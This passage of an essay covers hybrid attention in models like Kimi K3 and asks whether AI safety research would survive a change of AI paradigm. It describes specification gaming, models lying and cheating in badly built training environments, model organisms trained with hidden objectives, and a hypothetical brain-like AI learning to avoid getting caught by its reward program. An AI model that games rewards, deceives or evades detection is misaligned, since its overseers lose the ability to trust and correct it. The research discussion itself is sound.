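Lai and colleagues chose sparse attention partly because it could reuse existing software and hardware. Past investment did not stop MiniMax from replacing full attention, but it influenced the choice of replacement.

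### Kimi K3

Moonshot has since used linear attention in a much larger model, Kimi K3, which it launched in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 58 times as many as the model in the matched comparison (Kimi, 2026). According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of K3's 93 layers use KDA and 24 use full attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps the 69 KDA layers and makes the other 24 sparse, with each token attending to at most 2,048 selected positions. K3.1 Pro is one of the leading open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, and it has no full attention layers.

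K3 eases the worry that linear attention fails at scale, as MiniMax found with an older form of it. It does not show that the hybrid beats full attention at that size, because Moonshot has not published an otherwise identical model with full attention. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns computing power into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but that figure also reflects many changes besides the new attention. The company acknowledged that K3 trailed the best closed models of the time.

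Moonshot took on some of the switching costs that had worried MiniMax. Conventional prefix caching did not suit KDA, so Moonshot wrote its own version for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. It reports that its servers can now reuse saved work for more than 90% of the input in coding tasks. An early version of K3 did most of the team's late-stage kernel tuning. The next company to adopt KDA can use this software for free, so linear attention has also started to benefit from increasing returns.

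### Is K3.1 Pro still a transformer?

K3.1 Pro still alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, as the original 2017 transformer did, but it does not compare every token with every earlier one, which was the original's most distinctive operation. It would count as a transformer under the rules of a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which treat linear attention as a form of attention, but not under a definition that requires full attention.

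Moonshot could replace the parts separately, which matters more for lock-in. Users send a model text and get text back, so they don't need to know what its layers do. A company can change those layers without persuading its customers or rivals to change anything, unlike a railway changing its gauge. Increasing returns come only from shared kernels, serving software and expertise, and one well-funded company can build enough of those to get started.

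Other companies are mixing designs too. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 publicly documented releases. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 mixed different kinds of attention, but nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 did, as did 17 of the 27 from 2026. They picked the sample by hand, and their count includes models that merely combine full attention with attention to nearby tokens. They found that designs were diversifying but not converging on a successor. The leading closed laboratories publish little about their designs, so outsiders cannot tell how far they have moved from full attention.

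That secrecy could complicate a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. According to the terms reproduced in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle is betting that a "Transformer-like model" will still lead on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027, when the bet is due to be settled, and Rush is betting against it. If hybrids count as "Transformer-like", Frankle will almost certainly win. If they don't, settling the bet may require details that closed laboratories don't disclose. Manifold's traders, who use play money, have put Frankle's chances at 64%. On a similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 forecasters gave 98%. Both groups are small, and their estimates may date from different times.

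### Diffusion language models

Most language models write one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network. A diffusion language model starts with a passage of masked or scrambled tokens and improves many of them in each pass, so it can finish in far fewer passes. Mercury 3, which the startup Inception released in October 2026, is a diffusion model. The network that makes the predictions in these models is usually still a transformer, so a switch to diffusion would end left-to-right generation but leave the transformer in place.

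### Would laboratories adopt something new?

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while they can still improve language models by making them bigger. If that stopped working, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while they tried proposals they already had, before progress resumed.

The first claim is too strong for changes within the transformer. MiniMax and Moonshot both replaced full attention while scaling still worked, because it took a lot of compute on long texts. The claim is more plausible for bigger changes, which would put a whole training run at risk. Leaders of these companies are at least open to a new architecture. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom Dubach quotes, has bet that an undiscovered one will bring as large a gain as the transformer did.

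Alexander also estimates how soon a new paradigm might arrive, using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last. In the usual version, something that is *a* years old has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least another *t* years. Alexander correctly calculates that this gives transformers, which were nine years old in 2026, an even chance of lasting nine more years and a 25% chance of being displaced within three.

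The formula assumes that today is a random moment in the paradigm's life, and it uses no information about AI. The answer also depends on the chosen start date. Counting from ChatGPT in 2022 gives a 25% chance of a successor within 16 months, while counting from the start of modern deep learning in 2010 raises that period to more than five years. Alexander's own timeline, which dates multilayer neural networks to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010, allows a rough check. In 1976, when multilayer networks were nine years old, the formula would have given a 25% chance of a successor by 1979. The successor came in 2010, and the formula would have given a wait at least that long a probability of about 21%. Since a three-year wait and a 34-year one would both fit the formula, it is of little use for predicting when the next paradigm will arrive.

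The claim about fast adoption has better support. Moonshot took KDA from a 48-billion-parameter experiment to a 2.8-trillion-parameter product in under nine months. But KDA built on years of earlier research and ran on GPUs that the company already used. A less familiar design, such as the brain-like AI that the researcher Steven Byrnes forecasts, might first need new software and training methods. Alexander's guess of a few months is therefore reasonable for replacing attention but optimistic for replacing deep learning.

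## Would safety research on today's models survive a change of paradigm?

Safety researchers have already lived through one change of paradigm. In the 2010s, many of them expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go this way, by playing millions of games against itself. Nothing in that process would have taught it human values. As late as 2019, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun and others were debating whether AI could ever understand them, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* recounts. (This Transformer is a publication about AI.)

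Language models made it less urgent to work out how to convey values to a program that starts with none. They learn a good deal about human values from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone tries to teach them. A developer can now write in plain English that a model should be helpful and harmless, and the model can interpret those words fairly well.

Some earlier safety research carried over to language models. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips of behavior they preferred. Developers later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make language models more helpful.

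The idea of specification gaming, which means earning a reward in a way the programmer didn't intend, survived too. For example, one program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) notes that language models have also succeeded by lying and cheating when developers trained them in badly built environments. Neither RLHF nor specification gaming depends on how a system works inside, which probably helped them outlast the systems researchers first studied.

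### Starting with known methods

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. In 2016, Christiano proposed "prosaic AI alignment", research that assumes people will build advanced AI with roughly the methods they already have. If they did, advanced AI might arrive soon, and researchers could start work at once by experimenting on those methods.

Working with real systems also lets researchers learn from failure. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told the publication Transformer that safeguards can evolve step by step along with the models. But he thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

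Google DeepMind set out its safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). AGI here means AI that can match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan's first assumption about how AGI will develop is that the current paradigm continues. DeepMind defined that paradigm broadly, as learning combined with search, so the assumption would still hold if the transformer were replaced, and might hold even if language models were.

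They focused on measures that a developer can add to current systems, so that some protection is ready whenever it is needed. They also assumed that large jumps in capabilities are rare, which would give developers time to anticipate new risks. As a hedge, they recommended some slower research, including agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason) and mathematical methods for proving that software behaves correctly.

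### Repeating the research on a different AI

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, safety researcher Tim Hua considers what would happen if the first AI able to take over the world were not a language model. He counts a system as a language model, even if it has no attention layers, if developers first train it on large amounts of data about the world and then refine it with further training. His alternatives include systems that gain most of their abilities by updating a store of memories, and systems that learn to pursue goals before they know much about the world.

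Hua expects a surprising amount of safety research to transfer directly, because researchers could repeat it on the new AI. How much they could repeat depends on what each method requires.

| Kind of research | What it requires of the new AI |
|---|---|
| Security measures, such as access limits and activity logs | It runs on computers that people control |
| Tests of behavior | It produces outputs that people or other programs can judge |
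| Model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them | Researchers can train it to behave in a chosen way |
| Sparse decomposition, which splits a model's internal activity into separate parts | Only a few of those parts are active at a time |

In one kind of model organism experiment, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. To repeat this with a new kind of AI, they would have to train a new model, but they could keep the design of the experiment and perhaps much of the code. Reading a model's written reasoning, by contrast, works only if the model is designed to reason in text.

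Hua's main counterpoint is that the new AI might generalize (apply what it learned in training to new situations) differently from today's models. A test that reliably identifies flattering language models might then run on the new AI but predict nothing about its later behavior. Researchers could reuse the tests, but they would have to show again that each one works.

The paradigm could also shift from single models to systems built from many. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) argues that such a system may not be well behaved even if each language model in it is, because each model is given only a small part of the task. Research on single models could miss this problem even if nobody replaced the transformer.

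### Experiments on other architectures

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, seems more exposed to a change of architecture than behavioral testing. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tested three methods developed on transformers on two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV. One steers a model by adding to its internal activity, another reads its developing prediction partway through the network, and the third recovers correct answers from models trained to give false ones under certain conditions. Most worked, and the researchers improved some by using the fixed-size summary that recurrent models carry forward.

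In the same year, Junxuan Wang and colleagues used sparse decomposition to compare the features of a transformer and a Mamba model. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. They found that most features were similar in the two models, and that the circuits that continue a repeated pattern had a similar structure. But Mamba, unlike the transformer, stored information about each token one position late, so a researcher who assumed that the details were identical would have looked for that information in the wrong place.

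These results are encouraging evidence that safety research would survive the replacement of attention, a change already under way in hybrid models. They are much weaker evidence that it would survive the replacement of language models, since Mamba and RWKV also learn by predicting text. Both studies used models far smaller than Kimi K3.

Hua gives some reasons to expect interpretability to transfer further. A general AI does not need all its knowledge for any one task, so most of its parts should be inactive most of the time, whatever its design. Different systems that learn about the same world may also represent it in similar ways. If they do, researchers might be able to translate a new AI's internal activity into concepts they have already identified in language models, though they can't test this until such an AI exists.

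### Brain-like AI

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a much bigger change than the one from recurrent networks to transformers. By brain-like AI he means a system that works things out for itself using the same algorithms as the human brain, not a copy of a particular brain. He thinks it would have more in common with MuZero, a program that learned to play games through planning and reinforcement learning, than with a language model.

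Byrnes starts his argument with where a system gets its abilities. In pretraining, a language model learns to produce the word that comes next in a text, so it turns what it observes directly into behavior. People, by contrast, copy others when they want to, and seeing somebody they despise do something may put them off doing it. Byrnes thinks language models seem fairly nice because they have copied people, who usually are.

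A brain-like AI would learn about people without copying them. Suppose it watches Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns that people who queue get ice cream, and perhaps what Ahmed wants and believes. But none of this gives it a reason to care about Ahmed or respect the queue. Whatever it cares about has to come from its reward function, the code that scores its actions, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one that would make it kind.

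He uses a hypothetical example to illustrate how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. A model's chance of writing a certain difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95% of the improvement on that scale. The example clarifies his argument but isn't evidence for it.

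By early 2026 he had some better evidence. In one experiment, a model usually gave answers after this last kind of training that the earlier version could also find in a thousand tries. That suggests the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. He cautioned that researchers outside the leading laboratories may not know the latest methods.

If Byrnes is right, today's RLHF would be a poor guide to training a brain-like AI. RLHF gently pushes a model toward some of the behaviors it already learned in pretraining, whereas a brain-like AI would have to learn all its behavior from the reward. Byrnes argues that if the reward function were a program trained to recognize good behavior, a powerful learner would find the cases the program judges wrongly. The AI might also learn to avoid getting caught, since the program can penalize only the bad behavior it detects.

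This also affects what people can conclude from current models' good behavior. According to the publication Transformer, David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He also finds current models better aligned than he had expected. Byrnes agrees that language models have generally been fairly nice, but he doesn't think this is evidence about brain-like AI.

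The weakest part of his case is the forecast that such an AI will replace language models. Some readers of his posts replied that the brain's cortex seems to do something similar to a transformer, building a model of the world that predicts what comes next. If so, a successor might be a language model with some missing parts added, and it would keep the habits it learned from human text.

Byrnes thinks that developers who want language models to go far beyond human knowledge will need much more reinforcement learning, which would gradually weaken the influence of human text. Part of his worry therefore doesn't depend on a new architecture, and research on reward functions could be useful even if language models last.

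### Help from today's models

The second route in Hua's post is indirect. Language models may help to design, train and supervise whatever comes after them, so making them trustworthy could make their successors safer. Besides avoiding sabotage, they would have to try hard at research that is difficult to check, and admit when they fail.

DeepMind's researchers propose a form of this called amplified oversight. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judge decides between them. The judge can then penalize errors they would have missed on their own. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organization, told the publication Transformer that basic methods of using AI to extend human oversight had worked better than he expected. But he thinks much of this will stop working once models far exceed human ability.

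Byrnes doubts that oversight of this kind would work on an AI that learns continually. If such an AI had spent six months planning a new company, a weaker AI checking 0.1% of its decisions would lack the knowledge behind them, and might have to repeat most of the project to judge even one properly. Learning everything the stronger AI had learned might also change the weaker AI's own goals. The objection is strongest for long projects and much weaker when somebody can check the result separately, as with a mathematical proof.

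He also expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines or PyTorch, because they struggle with ideas far from their training data. This now looks too pessimistic, since AI has solved major open problems in mathematics. But a single proof, however difficult, doesn't test his narrower claim that language models can't keep building new concepts on top of one another for years, as human societies have done. He thinks they can't because most of what they know is fixed after training.

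Hua acknowledges that well-aligned language models may also be better at building dangerous successors. If they speed up that work more than safety research, they could leave less time to prepare.

Direct transfer also depends on how much time researchers have. Hua assumes that the new AI would not be wildly superhuman at first and that researchers could train it to do specific things, which would let them rerun their experiments. Byrnes expects a new paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in at most about two years, and possibly in no time at all. If that left researchers no chance to rerun their experiments, being able to repeat them in principle would be of little use.

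### Principles that carry over

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, recommends choosing work that will last. His example in *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* is a theorem the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918, which shows that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. If the laws stay the same over time, for example, energy is conserved. Noether's proof applied only to classical physics, but the principle carried over to quantum mechanics and helped physicists work out what the new laws could be.

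Wentworth therefore doesn't recommend trying to jump straight to the next paradigm. Knowing where the current theory fails still leaves too many possible replacements, and general principles help narrow them down. In his own research, he looks for results about information that should hold even if the underlying mathematics changes.

Wentworth bases his warning on interpretability research. Chris Olah's team had done impressive work on image networks but, in Wentworth's view, had to restart from almost nothing when it turned to transformers. He admits that this is an outsider's impression. The team's central idea, that networks contain meaningful features connected into circuits, did carry over, but most of its detailed knowledge of particular networks did not.

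By February 2022, Wentworth had also predicted that the next paradigm was less than five years away. Almost five years later, the leading systems are still language models, though developers have changed the attention layers and use much more reinforcement learning. Whether he was right depends on how big a change counts as a new paradigm. If it has to replace language models, his prediction looks wrong.

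### What the dispute turns on

Suppose the paradigm lasts with probability *p*, and a share *t* of the work would still be useful if it didn't. On average, the work then keeps *p* + (1 − *p*)*t* of its value. This formula helps separate disagreements about *p* from disagreements about *t*. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Chance that the paradigm lasts | *t* = 0.1 | *t* = 0.4 | *t* = 0.9 |
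|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| *p* = 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.4, the work keeps 58% of its value even though the paradigm will probably change. How long the paradigm lasts matters a great deal when little transfers, as the first column shows, but hardly at all when almost everything does. Hua and Byrnes could therefore agree that language models will be replaced and still disagree about whether to study them, because they expect very different values of *t*.

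The formula gives safety work equal weight whether or not the paradigm changes. Byrnes would object, since he thinks brain-like AI would be far more dangerous. If safety work mattered five times as much after a change of paradigm, the same research would keep (0.3 + 5 × 0.7 × 0.4) / (0.3 + 5 × 0.7), or about 45%, of its possible value. This figure gets closer to *t* as the assumed danger of the successor increases.

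Even if the figure is low, it isn't clear what researchers should do instead. Work aimed at one successor is wasted if a different one arrives, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that research on distant problems may produce safeguards that prove impractical or unnecessary. But few people study brain-like AI, so one more researcher might make a bigger difference there than among the many who work on language models.

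The value of *p* also depends on how soon the work is meant to produce results. Suppose an interpretability team chooses to build tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text, which might take 18 months or less to produce results, instead of working toward a full explanation of how neural networks work, which might take ten years.

A paradigm is more likely to last 18 months than ten years, so this choice raises *p*. It needn't lower *t*, because Hua thinks tools that turn internal activity into text might work on other kinds of AI. The risk lies in giving up a fuller understanding of how networks learn, which might have taken much longer to pay off but is the kind of knowledge that Wentworth would expect to outlast the transformer.
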